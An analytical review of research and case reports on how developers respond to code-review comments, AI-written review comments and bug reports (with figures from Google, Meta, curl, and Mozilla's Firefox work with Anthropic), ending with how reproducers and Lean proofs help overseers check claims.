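Code reviewers can usually see what earlier reviewers have written. A comment about one bug might help the next reviewer find similar bugs, or distract them from different ones. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this with 85 people, most of them professional programmers. Each person reviewed one of two short programs, both of which contained three bugs, two of the same type. About half saw a comment pointing out one of the matching bugs, and the researchers recorded whether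 they found the other two.

In the first program, the matching bugs would cause a crash if another part of the program passed in an empty value ("null"). Reviewers often ignore this possibility because they expect the other part to prevent it. In the second program, the matching bugs were errors in unusual cases, which reviewers normally look for.

| Bug | Found with a comment visible | Found without a comment |
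|---|---|---|
| First program, matching bug | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First program, different bug | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second program, matching bug | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Second program, different bug | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

Only the first row shows a significant difference. The comment seems to have reminded people of a kind of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. When they already knew to look for that kind, the comment made no clear difference. A critique of an unfamiliar fault can therefore also serve as an example when the reader searches the rest of the work for similar faults.

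Spadini and colleagues found no evidence that the comments distracted people from the other type of bug, but the groups were too small to rule it out. In the first program, 67% of those who saw the comment found the other bug, compared with 82% of those who did not see it. Participants' own impressions were unreliable. In the second program, half of those asked said the comment had influenced them extremely, but people who saw it did not find significantly more bugs.

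The comments in this experiment were always correct. A false comment might lead the next reviewer to look for more examples of a fault that does not exist, or the reviewer might check it and discover the mistake. Repeating Spadini and colleagues' experiment with the comment pointing to a line that has nothing wrong with it could test which happens.

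## Field records of review comments written by machines

Static analysers were flagging faults in code long before chatbots could. They examine a program without running it and report likely faults, such as a possible division by zero. A developer who ignores a colleague's comment may wait longer for approval, but ignoring a machine's comment usually carries no penalty. Social pressure therefore affects developers' responses to machines less than their responses to people.

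### Warnings from static analysers

Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, call a warning an "effective false positive" if developers who see it take no positive action. This includes warnings about real faults that the developer does not understand, and leaves out mistaken warnings that lead the developer to change the code anyway to make it easier to read. Google allows analysers that comment during code review to produce up to 10% effective false positives. This limit keeps developers willing to read the warnings, but it sets a minimum for the share of warnings they act on, rather than the share that are correct.

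At Google, programmers kept reporting a correct warning as wrong until the team reworded it. The analyser was checking calls to a function that inserts values into a text wherever the programmer has written the placeholder `%s`. Some programmers used other placeholders, which the function does not accept, and the analyser warned that they had supplied too many values. About once a week, somebody counted the placeholders and the values, found that the numbers matched and reported the warning as wrong. The team rewrote it to say that the function accepts only `%s`. The new wording described the same fault but made clear which fact to check, and the complaints stopped.

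The timing of a comment also affects whether developers act on it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes Infer, an analyser that at first ran overnight on all of the company's Android code. Its team assigned 20 to 30 of the warnings to developers, who fixed almost none of them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false. The team then had Infer comment on new changes during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported. The developers explained that a warning from the overnight list forced them to switch from one problem to another, often in code they had never worked on. During review, they were already thinking about the code.

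Infer's rate of false alarms was the same in both arrangements, but the overnight list covered old code, while the review comments covered only problems that a change had just introduced. Old code has already been tested and used, so its remaining faults may matter less. Developers surveyed for *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* considered 74% of the issues flagged while they were building new code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the shared program. In a week-long campaign in 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings about existing code and fixed only 640. Better timing probably made Infer's warnings easier to check, but it may not explain the whole increase.

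### Comments that led to changes in the code

AI review tools can comment on almost any kind of fault, and developers ignored most of what the early ones wrote. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, collected 22,326 comments by 16 tools on GitHub. They examined the responses to 4,486 of these comments, from four of the tools, and to 1,166 human comments from the same projects and periods. They used one AI model to check whether each comment made a specific suggestion and another to check whether the merged code implemented it. The models were 91.5% accurate at identifying comments that had led to changes, based on 150 comments that people had also labelled.

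| Source | Attached to | Led to a change, all comments | Led to a change, specific comments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | Lines | 60.0% | 79% |
| ai-pr-reviewer, by CodeRabbit | Lines | 19.2% | 25.7% |
| ai-codereviewer | Lines | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | Whole file | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| code-review-gpt | Whole file | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The last column's figures for human reviewers and ChatGPT-CodeReview are derived from the paper's other tables. The column excludes praise, summaries, advice such as "test thoroughly", and cases where the outcome was unclear. A specific comment can still be wrong, and the study did not measure correctness.

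Developers acted on comments about particular lines more often than comments about whole files, perhaps because they didn't have to search for the relevant code. But there were only two tools of each kind, so other differences between them could explain much of the gap. CodeRabbit's tool gave its AI model over 400 words of instructions, including a warning against generalities. ChatGPT-CodeReview, which commented on whole files, gave its model a short, generic request and mostly used GPT-3.5, an older model than the GPT-4 family that the line-based tools almost always used. When ChatGPT-CodeReview used a GPT-4 model, developers acted on 16.4% of its specific comments, more than twice the rate for ai-codereviewer, which commented on lines.

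Comments that consisted mostly of code had the highest uptake. The next table covers specific comments only.

| Share of the comment that is code | AI comments that led to a change | Human comments that led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 71.2% |
| Up to 11% | 7.2% | 65.6% |
| 11% to 26% | 5.7% | 75.8% |
| 26% to 52% | 10.5% | 78.5% |
| More than 52% | 23.2% | 89.9% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about 19 percentage points for both machines and people, so the advantage of code-heavy comments is not specific to AI. Some of the difference among AI comments could be because better tools write more code, but the amount of code still helped predict uptake in a statistical model that controlled for which tool wrote the comment.

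Developers were also more likely to act on comments they had requested. ChatGPT-CodeReview's specific comments led to changes 12.8% of the time when someone had triggered the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically. People who ask for a review have presumably set aside time to read it.

### Comments that people marked as resolved

A later study reported much higher uptake. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments by three AI agents in 341 large Python projects. People had marked as resolved about 73% of the threads started by GitHub Copilot, 67% of those started by Cursor and 55% of those started by OpenAI's Codex. (The title comes from one developer's reply to a comment by Copilot.)

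The researchers then looked for features that distinguished useful comments from the rest. They counted a comment as useful if a person had resolved its thread or had replied that the problem was fixed. By this definition, 75.5% of the comments that included replacement code were useful, compared with 64.6% of the others. The table shows odds ratios from a model that considered several features together. A ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with higher odds that a comment was useful.

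| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Includes a suggested fix | 1.62 |
| Cites a rule | 1.14 |
| States a benefit of the change | 1.09 |
| Gives an example | 1.08 |
| Length (on a logarithmic scale) | 0.93 |
| Contains any explanation | 0.59 |

An odds ratio of 1.62 would raise a comment's chance of being useful from 65% to about 75%. Length had a small effect. If the scale uses natural logarithms, doubling a comment's length lowers the odds by about 5%.

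The figure for explanations is weak evidence for leaving them out, because the comments without explanations were an unusual group. There were only 653 of them, a little over 1% of the total, and 89% dealt with surface matters such as documentation, layout and names. A comment that corrects a spelling mistake needs no explanation and is easy to accept. Among comments on functional faults, only 16 had no explanation, and having one had no significant effect in the model. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a critic stopped explaining serious faults.

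Comments that described a situation in which the code would fail, the kind of explanation closest to a witness, were taken up somewhat less often. Such descriptions were not a significant predictor of uptake once the model accounted for other features. Low uptake would not make the format bad, because a developer can test the situation and find that the comment is wrong.

Together, these features predicted usefulness only weakly. The model's AUC was 0.58, which means it would rank a random useful comment above a random one that was not useful 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Copilot wrote most of the comments, and the same features predicted little about the usefulness of comments from Cursor and Codex.

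The paper also says that it covers only pull requests created up to December 2023, which is impossible because these agents were not yet reviewing code. The date is probably a misprint, but it leaves unclear which versions of the agents the results describe.

### Why the rates differ so much

Sun and colleagues counted changes in the code, while Cynthia and colleagues mostly counted clicks, such as marking a comment thread as resolved. Suppose that an AI writes 100 comments, and a developer changes the code in response to 17 of them and resolves those threads. The developer decides that another 50 are wrong or trivial, resolves those threads to clear the page, and leaves the remaining 33 open. Uptake is 17% when measured by code changes and 67% when measured by resolved threads.

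The click-based measure can also miss comments that developers accepted. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in unresolved threads and found that in 114 of them the developer had agreed with the agent or made the change. They counted such cases as useful where they could, but most unresolved comments had no reply. They acknowledge that people may also resolve threads without finding the comments useful, but did not measure how often this happened.

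The choice of measure, rather than newer AI models, probably accounts for much of the gap between the higher rates and Sun and colleagues' results. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied review conversations in 300 projects up to November 2025, with AI reviewers that included Copilot and Cursor. It measured whether suggested code reached the merged program, which happened for 16.6% of suggestions by AI agents and 56.5% of those by people. These figures are close to Sun and colleagues' results, even though the agents were newer.

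Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 332,693 comments by a later version of CodeRabbit, of which 31,073 had received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments with replies and rejected 56.3%, while the rest led to discussion. Counting only these comments could exaggerate the rate of rejection, because developers who agree can make the change without replying, while those who disagree may want to explain why.

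### Cheaper checking or cheaper compliance

A suggested fix could lead developers to act on more comments by making each comment easier to check, or by saving them from writing the code, whether or not the comment is right. Only easier checking should lead them to accept fewer false comments. None of these studies separated correct comments from false ones, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether suggested fixes make checking easier.

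Cynthia and colleagues found that suggested fixes helped more with functional faults (odds ratio 1.67) than with matters such as documentation, names and structure (1.46), and the 95% intervals did not overlap. If fixes worked mainly by making comments easier to check, they should help more with names and documentation. A developer can judge a new variable name or a corrected sentence of documentation just by reading it, but new code for a functional fault is harder to judge and does not prove that the old code fails. The result fits better with the explanation that fixes make comments easier to act on, since a fix for a functional fault probably saves the developer more work.

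Comments with fixes may be correct more often, because an AI that can write a fix may have understood the fault better. AI reviewers may also offer fixes mainly for simple faults, which are easier to deal with. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Cynthia and colleagues attached fixes to comments at random, so they cannot rule out either possibility.

Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, ran randomised trials at Meta of AI-written fixes for review comments, although people wrote the comments. When a reviewer asked for a change, GPT-4o wrote the code for it. The system displayed the code only if it passed automated checks and tests, or if the reviewer approved it. Meta compared reviews with and without these fixes. The fixes were visible to reviewers in one trial and collapsed in the other, and code authors could see them in both.

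| Change compared with no AI fixes | Fixes visible to reviewers | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the code | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
| Time from publication to closing | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |

The paper reports the increase in viewing time as 5.5% in its text but 6.7% in its table. Reviewers said they felt they had to read and vet each fix before approving the change. Reviews took longer when more fixes were shown, even if the reviewer neither approved nor rejected them. Because the reviewers had written the comments, they already knew what was wrong, and a fix only gave them more code to check.

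Collapsing the fixes seems to have removed most of this burden, but the second trial was too imprecise to be sure. The 95% interval for viewing time, inferred from the trial's p-value, runs from roughly a 4% decrease to a 7% increase, which includes the slowdown in the first trial. Authors applied fixes for almost the same share of the comments that called for a code change, 10.7% when reviewers could see the fixes and 10.5% when they were collapsed. Asking reviewers to vet the fixes therefore took their time without noticeably changing how often authors applied them. Vetting may have kept authors from applying bad fixes, but the trials did not measure that.

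Authors applied only about a fifth of the fixes they saw, even though accepting one took little more than a click. Meta then replaced GPT-4o with two models trained on its own code and past review comments. Fixes from the better model exactly matched the code that engineers had written in 68% of test cases, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. Authors applied its fixes for 19.7% of the comments that called for a change, nearly twice the earlier rate. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that authors' decisions depended on the quality of the fix as well as its convenience. Authors who rejected a fix could still act on the comment by writing their own code.

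A concrete suggestion can help a developer check a critique, as in a discussion that Sun and colleagues reproduce. CodeRabbit's tool posted a comment recommending that a test check whether thinning out a series of measurements preserved its start and end times, with code requiring an exact match. An experienced developer replied that rounding would make this code fail. The tool then proposed allowing a difference of 0.02 seconds, and the developer adopted the idea. Advice to check the range more carefully would have given the developer nothing so definite to test. But a developer who accepted the first version without running it would have added a faulty test.

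*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people trusted AI suggestions too much, or judged code by whether it was readable, looked plausible or passed tests. Overall, the evidence suggests that including a fix in a review comment makes it easier for code authors to comply and sometimes helps them check the comment's claim, but gives reviewers more to check.

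### Why newcomers accept more comments

In the study by Sun and colleagues, newcomers were more likely than experienced developers to act on AI comments. Developers with at most 124 previous commits (saved sets of changes) acted on 16.1% of specific AI comments, while those with more than 1,013 acted on 3.3%. Newcomers may have needed the advice more, or they may have been less able to tell when it was wrong.

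Newcomers did not clearly accept more human comments than experienced authors, as they also would have if they simply obeyed every reviewer. They acted on about 80% of human comments, but so did authors with 320 to 1,013 commits. The most experienced group acted on 61%, but received only 28 human comments. Pressure to satisfy a human reviewer could still hide a difference between the groups.

The unresolved discussions in Cynthia and colleagues' study are more revealing. The researchers called the most active fifth of each project's developers "core" and the rest "peripheral". Peripheral developers objected that the agent was factually wrong in 19% of their discussions, compared with 11% for core developers, so they were willing to challenge it. But they defended the code as a deliberate design choice in only 17% of discussions, compared with 29% for core developers. (The percentages are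 derived from the paper's counts.)

To reject a comment on design grounds, a developer has to know why the code is the way it is. In one case that Lin and colleagues describe, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a function and supplied the code. The developer declined because the program was still a prototype and was not supposed to have error handling. The suggested code was easy to read but did not show whether the project needed it, so someone new to the project might have added it, believing it to be an improvement. Newcomers' higher uptake therefore probably reflects some useful lessons and some comments that a better-informed developer would have rejected.

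Cynthia and colleagues also report that core developers accounted for 78% of the resolved Copilot comments whose threads the pull request's author had closed. They do not report how many comments each group received, so this figure does not show that core developers accept comments more readily.

### Whether accepted comments were correct

None of these studies had independent experts check whether accepted comments were correct. The next best evidence is the reasons developers gave for rejecting comments. Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to classify the replies to CodeRabbit, after confirming on a sample that its labels agreed substantially with people's. In 43% of rejections, or 24% of all comments with replies, the developer said the alleged problem did not exist. In another 42%, the comment was valid but conflicted with a deliberate trade-off or the developer's preferences. The remaining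 rejected comments were redundant or outside the scope of the pull request.

Some of the false alarms would have been hard for an outsider to recognise. In one, CodeRabbit flagged a "critical" fault that would make a program load new pages forever. The developer replied that the server determines whether there is another page, so the loading would stop. The comment pointed to the right lines and proposed a solution, but the information needed to reject the claim was in another part of the system. The claim would have been easier to test if the comment had described a sequence of server replies that would keep the loop going.

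A reviewer's comments can be mostly correct even when developers act on few of them. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes an AI reviewer at ByteDance whose precision reached 75.0%. Its "Outdated Rate", which the company uses to estimate how often developers accept a comment, was 26.7% for Go code. If both figures applied to the same 100 comments, developers would have left at least 48 correct ones unaddressed.

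Google's AutoCommenter posted code review comments that linked to the company's coding guidelines. In *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), 15 developers rated comments that had received explicit feedback from users. The raters often could not see how the guideline related to the code, even when the code did violate it, so a comment that links to a rule also needs to explain how the rule applies to that line. Some comments were correct but hardly worth acting on, such as one about a missing full stop. The raters considered correctness and usefulness together, so their ratings don't measure precision.

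Developers can also disagree sharply about AI reviewers. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers rated automated comments on 38 pull requests at 3.46 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, that is close to the largest spread possible, so many ratings must have been near the two ends. The average and standard deviation don't show whether the people who liked the comments had checked them.

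Zhong and colleagues came closest to examining the results of accepting suggestions, by measuring code before and after developers adopted 8,985 of them. Suggestions by AI agents increased the size and complexity of the code significantly more than suggestions by people did. The larger increase could come from unnecessary code or from useful additions, such as a needed check for missing values. The researchers did not test whether the adopted suggestions had fixed real faults or introduced new ones.

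## Surveys and cases: bug reports with and without a reproducible test

Review comments reach people who are already looking at the code, but a bug report often comes from a stranger and concerns code its recipients may not have touched for years. The recipients have to work out what the reporter saw, whether the program really does it, and whether it is supposed to.

### What developers wanted and what reporters sent

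Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, surveyed experienced developers and bug reporters at the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. After discarding inconsistent answers, they had responses from 130 developers and 215 reporters. Developers marked which of 16 items they had used to fix bugs, then chose up to three that had helped most. Reporters marked which items they had supplied, chose up to three that were hardest to supply, and guessed which three mattered most to developers.

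| Item in the report | Developers: among the most helpful | Reporters: among the hardest to supply | Reporters: among the most relevant to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 83% | 51% | 78% |
| Stack trace | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| Test case | 51% | 75% | 43% |
| Observed behaviour | 33% | 2% | 33% |
| Screenshot | 26% | 8% | 5% |
| Expected behaviour | 22% | 3% | 22% |
| Code example | 14% | 43% | 9% |
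| Severity | 0% | 5% | 2% |

(A stack trace lists the functions a program was in the middle of running when it failed. The first two columns of figures cover only people who had used or supplied the item.)

Developers most valued the items that let them see the failure for themselves or narrowed down where to look. Reporters' ranking of what mattered closely matched the developers' (a correlation of 0.839, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). But what reporters supplied had almost no relation to what developers found most helpful (−0.035). Few reporters included test cases, which save developers work, and Bettenburg and colleagues think this is because test cases are so hard to produce.

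A faulty reproducer can be worse than none. Of the developers who had encountered errors in the steps to reproduce, 79% ranked them among the three problems that caused the most delay. If the steps do not produce the failure, the developer cannot tell whether the bug does not exist or the steps are wrong. A correct reproducer can also take a long time to set up. One developer wrote that if setup took more than about an hour, the bug would have to be quite serious to get attention.

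These results are volunteers' opinions rather than measured times. Bettenburg and colleagues also examined 150,000 bug reports and found that developers fixed bugs sooner when the report contained a stack trace. But the time a bug stayed open had almost no correlation with how highly developers rated the report (0.068 at most), because that time can also depend on how urgent or difficult the problem is. Fix time is therefore a poor measure of how easy a report was to check.

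### AI-written reports at curl

For most of the time since that survey, even a bad bug report took some effort to write. AI removed that barrier, and few projects have described the effects in as much detail as curl, a free program and code library for transferring data. In *The pressure*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion.

From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit). The programme received 520 reports in its first six years, according to Stenberg's *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* (2025). The team confirmed 78 as vulnerabilities and classed another 104 as bugs that were not vulnerabilities. The reporters' precision was therefore about 35% for identifying a real bug, but only 15% for identifying a vulnerability.

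Then the share of genuine vulnerabilities collapsed, and later recovered.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 520 in total | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| From March 2026 | More than 1 a day by May | 15% to 16% |

The middle row comes from *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). Stenberg judged about a fifth of that year's reports to be AI slop, meaning careless AI output. Others were poor but not recognisably machine-written. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With one report in 20 genuine, the team would have spent 30 to 240 hours for every vulnerability it confirmed, assuming that false reports took as long as real ones. At the earlier rate of 15%, the figure would have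 been 10 to 80 hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Reports made with AI could still be valid. In a weekly email in December 2025, Stenberg called two of that week's six reports slop, but people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

The curl project first tried rules aimed at the reporters. According to the news site LWN, Stenberg added a form where reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

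Stenberg suspected that the money had attracted the bad reports, but he acknowledged in the same announcement that other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had not seen a meaningful rise in volume. He also wrote that AI-written pull requests had not burdened curl in the same way, because about 200 automated jobs test each one and nobody on the team has to look at it until it passes, whereas a vulnerability report written in prose went straight to a person.

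By March 2026 the slop was no longer a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported that almost every security report now showed signs of AI help and that most were very good. The confirmed share in the table's last row comes from a summary of the post on daily.dev. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Django and Wireshark, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The improvement was not universal. ITPro reported that Google had paused its open-source bounty over automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

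The cause of the recovery at curl is unclear because the project had stopped paying for reports and had moved them to a different website and back while AI models were improving. The percentages also combine reports with and without reproducers, so they don't measure how much a reproducer helped.

Better reports did not reduce the team's work. In May 2026 they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. A false report needs no more work once someone rejects it, but after confirming a genuine one, Stenberg still had to judge how serious it was, write a patch, find out when the fault entered the code, draft a public advisory and discuss all this with the reporter. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication with half the release cycle still to go. The project then refused all vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, according to its announcement of the pause. According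 to *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), the flood of reports had not really slowed by August in other projects whose security teams include Stenberg.

curl's current disclosure policy includes a rule about format. Reporters should explain the problem briefly in their own words and should not paste in long AI-generated explanations. The policy also moves problems of low or medium severity to the public issue tracker, where anyone can help check and fix them, and preferably in the form of a pull request, which the automated jobs can test first.

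### Crashing test cases for Firefox

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. According to Anthropic, the model reported its first one after 20 minutes. Three of the company's researchers confirmed it, then sent Mozilla a description and a patch that Claude had written and they had checked. By then, Claude had found 50 more inputs that made the browser crash.

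After seeing a few more manually checked reports, Mozilla asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each report, including crashes that might not be security-related. In 2025, curl wanted the opposite from strangers. The recipient can confirm a test case that crashes the browser so quickly that the sender has little reason to check it first, and Mozilla was better placed than Anthropic to decide which crashes mattered.

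Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, in which Mozilla counted 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity, and 90 other bugs. These add up to 112, so nearly every report seems to have described a real bug, but only about a fifth described a vulnerability. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* (2026) calls it critical that the reports came with minimal test cases, which let its security team reproduce each problem quickly. Engineers began to fix the bugs within hours. A minimal test is quicker to run and leaves less code to search for the cause.

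The evidence about proposed patches is weaker. Anthropic wrote that the Firefox team had named minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the problem, and candidate patches as key to trusting the reports. Mozilla praised the test cases in its own post but did not mention patches. Anthropic also advised maintainers to examine an AI-written patch as strictly as any other outsider's. It used its own tools to test whether the original failure still occurred after the patch and whether the program's other tests still passed, but it did not promise that a patch that passed both checks was ready to use. Bettenburg and colleagues cite an earlier study by Weimer, in which developers were three times as likely to address automatically generated reports if they came with patches, but this result measures how often developers acted on reports, not how hard the reports were to check.

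*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a system that Mozilla later built to find bugs. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 read the code and reported suspected faults, but they produced too many false alarms to be practical. The new system requires the AI to write and run a test case for each suspected fault. The system can then discard any fault that it cannot reproduce, before a person sees it. Using Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, Mozilla found 271 of the security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150. It fixed 423 security bugs across its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to this work.

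Mozilla credits both the better models and the better system, and does not separate their effects. The comparison with curl is weaker still, because the Firefox reports came from a well-known company whose staff had agreed with Mozilla on what to send. One developer in the 2008 survey admitted spending longer on vague reports from well-known reporters than on those from strangers. Reporters who supply reproducers may also be more careful in other ways, so their reports might have been more accurate and easier to check even without the reproducers. Mozilla could also assign several engineering teams to the first batch, and Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) points out that many open-source projects have far fewer resources. A fairer test would remove the reproducers from a random half of the reports and compare how long maintainers took to reach the right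 decision with and without them.

### What a reproducer settles

Suppose a stranger sends curl's maintainers a short program that uses curl's library, claiming that it exposes a vulnerability. A maintainer runs the program and it crashes. The maintainer now knows that the crash happens, at least on that computer with that version of curl, without having to trust the stranger or follow a long explanation.

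But the crash may not break any of curl's rules. The project promises secure behaviour only when programs use its library as documented. If the stranger's program calls a function in a way the documentation warns against, the crash is probably the stranger's mistake. Sometimes the documentation is at fault. In one week of April 2026, the team received seven reports and confirmed one as a vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in an email about that week that several recent reports had turned out to concern unclear documentation. Rerunning the program cannot settle what the documentation should have said. Similarly, the failing test for the median function was right only if its author wanted the average of the middle two values.

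The crash may also be real but unimportant. Curl's policy usually doesn't treat a crash as a vulnerability if a malicious server can cause it but do nothing worse, because such a server can already cause similar trouble by stalling. Mozilla gives even a safe crash a security rating, though a low one, and it rates certain memory errors high as soon as a standard tool detects them, without proof that an attacker could use them. The same kind of reproducer can therefore support a security claim in one project but not in another.

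Mozilla's rule saves a lot of checking, because it is much harder to show that a fault is dangerous than to show that it exists. When Anthropic asked Claude to turn the Firefox bugs into working attacks, Claude succeeded in only two cases out of several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, and only in a test version with some of the browser's protections removed. But the rule also means that Mozilla will sometimes treat a harmless fault as urgent. Even an expert's severity rating may not suit everyone. Stenberg (2026) explains in *a CVE dispute* that the curl team cannot know how people use the program, so users affected by a fault may rate it differently.

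A test can also fail because of unfair conditions. curl rejects vulnerabilities that exist only in its test programs, in experimental features that are off by default, or in unreleased code. Mozilla allows a test to alter Firefox itself only when testing the barrier around the isolated process that runs web pages. This barrier is meant to stop an attacker who takes over that process from controlling the rest of the browser. The AI may rewrite code that runs inside the process, because an attacker there could do the same. If it changed code outside the process, the test would show a weakness in a modified browser that nobody uses. An overseer who only runs the test sees the same failure either way, so to tell the two apart they have to read the test or ask someone who can.

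Specialists' findings also need this kind of judgment. In June 2026 an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week-long review of curl's code and gave the project a list of 22 issues. Stenberg wrote in a June 12 email that the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

### A refutation checked by machine

A single failing input refutes the claim that a program always works, but some claims have no single counterexample. One is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which was about polyhedra, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The conjecture was that, for some fixed polynomial such as n³ or n⁵⁰, you can always get from one corner of a polyhedron with n sides to any other by walking along at most that many edges.

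No single polyhedron can refute the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, because a larger polynomial would always allow for it. A refutation has to prove that every polynomial fails for some polyhedron. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of this, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* and Gil Kalai in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (both November 2026). The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language.

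An overseer who trusts Lean does not need to follow the argument. But Lean only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Someone still has to check that this statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture being false. Compare these two:

1. For every polynomial p, there is a polyhedron with n sides and two corners more than p(n) edges apart.
2. There is a polynomial p, and a polyhedron with n sides and two corners more than p(n) edges apart.

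The first refutes the conjecture. The second is trivial, since p can be zero and any two corners of a cube are more than zero edges apart. Lean would accept a correct proof of either.

The definitions need the same attention. If the formal definition of a route left out some of a polyhedron's edges, the shortest routes would come out too long, and a valid proof might refute a different claim from the conjecture. The overseer also has to check that the proof does not rely on an extra assumption, and Lean can list the assumptions it uses. All this is usually much shorter to read than the proof. A mathematician who knows the conjecture and can read Lean could check it without understanding why the proof works, but someone who knows neither would have to trust someone else that the formal statement is right.
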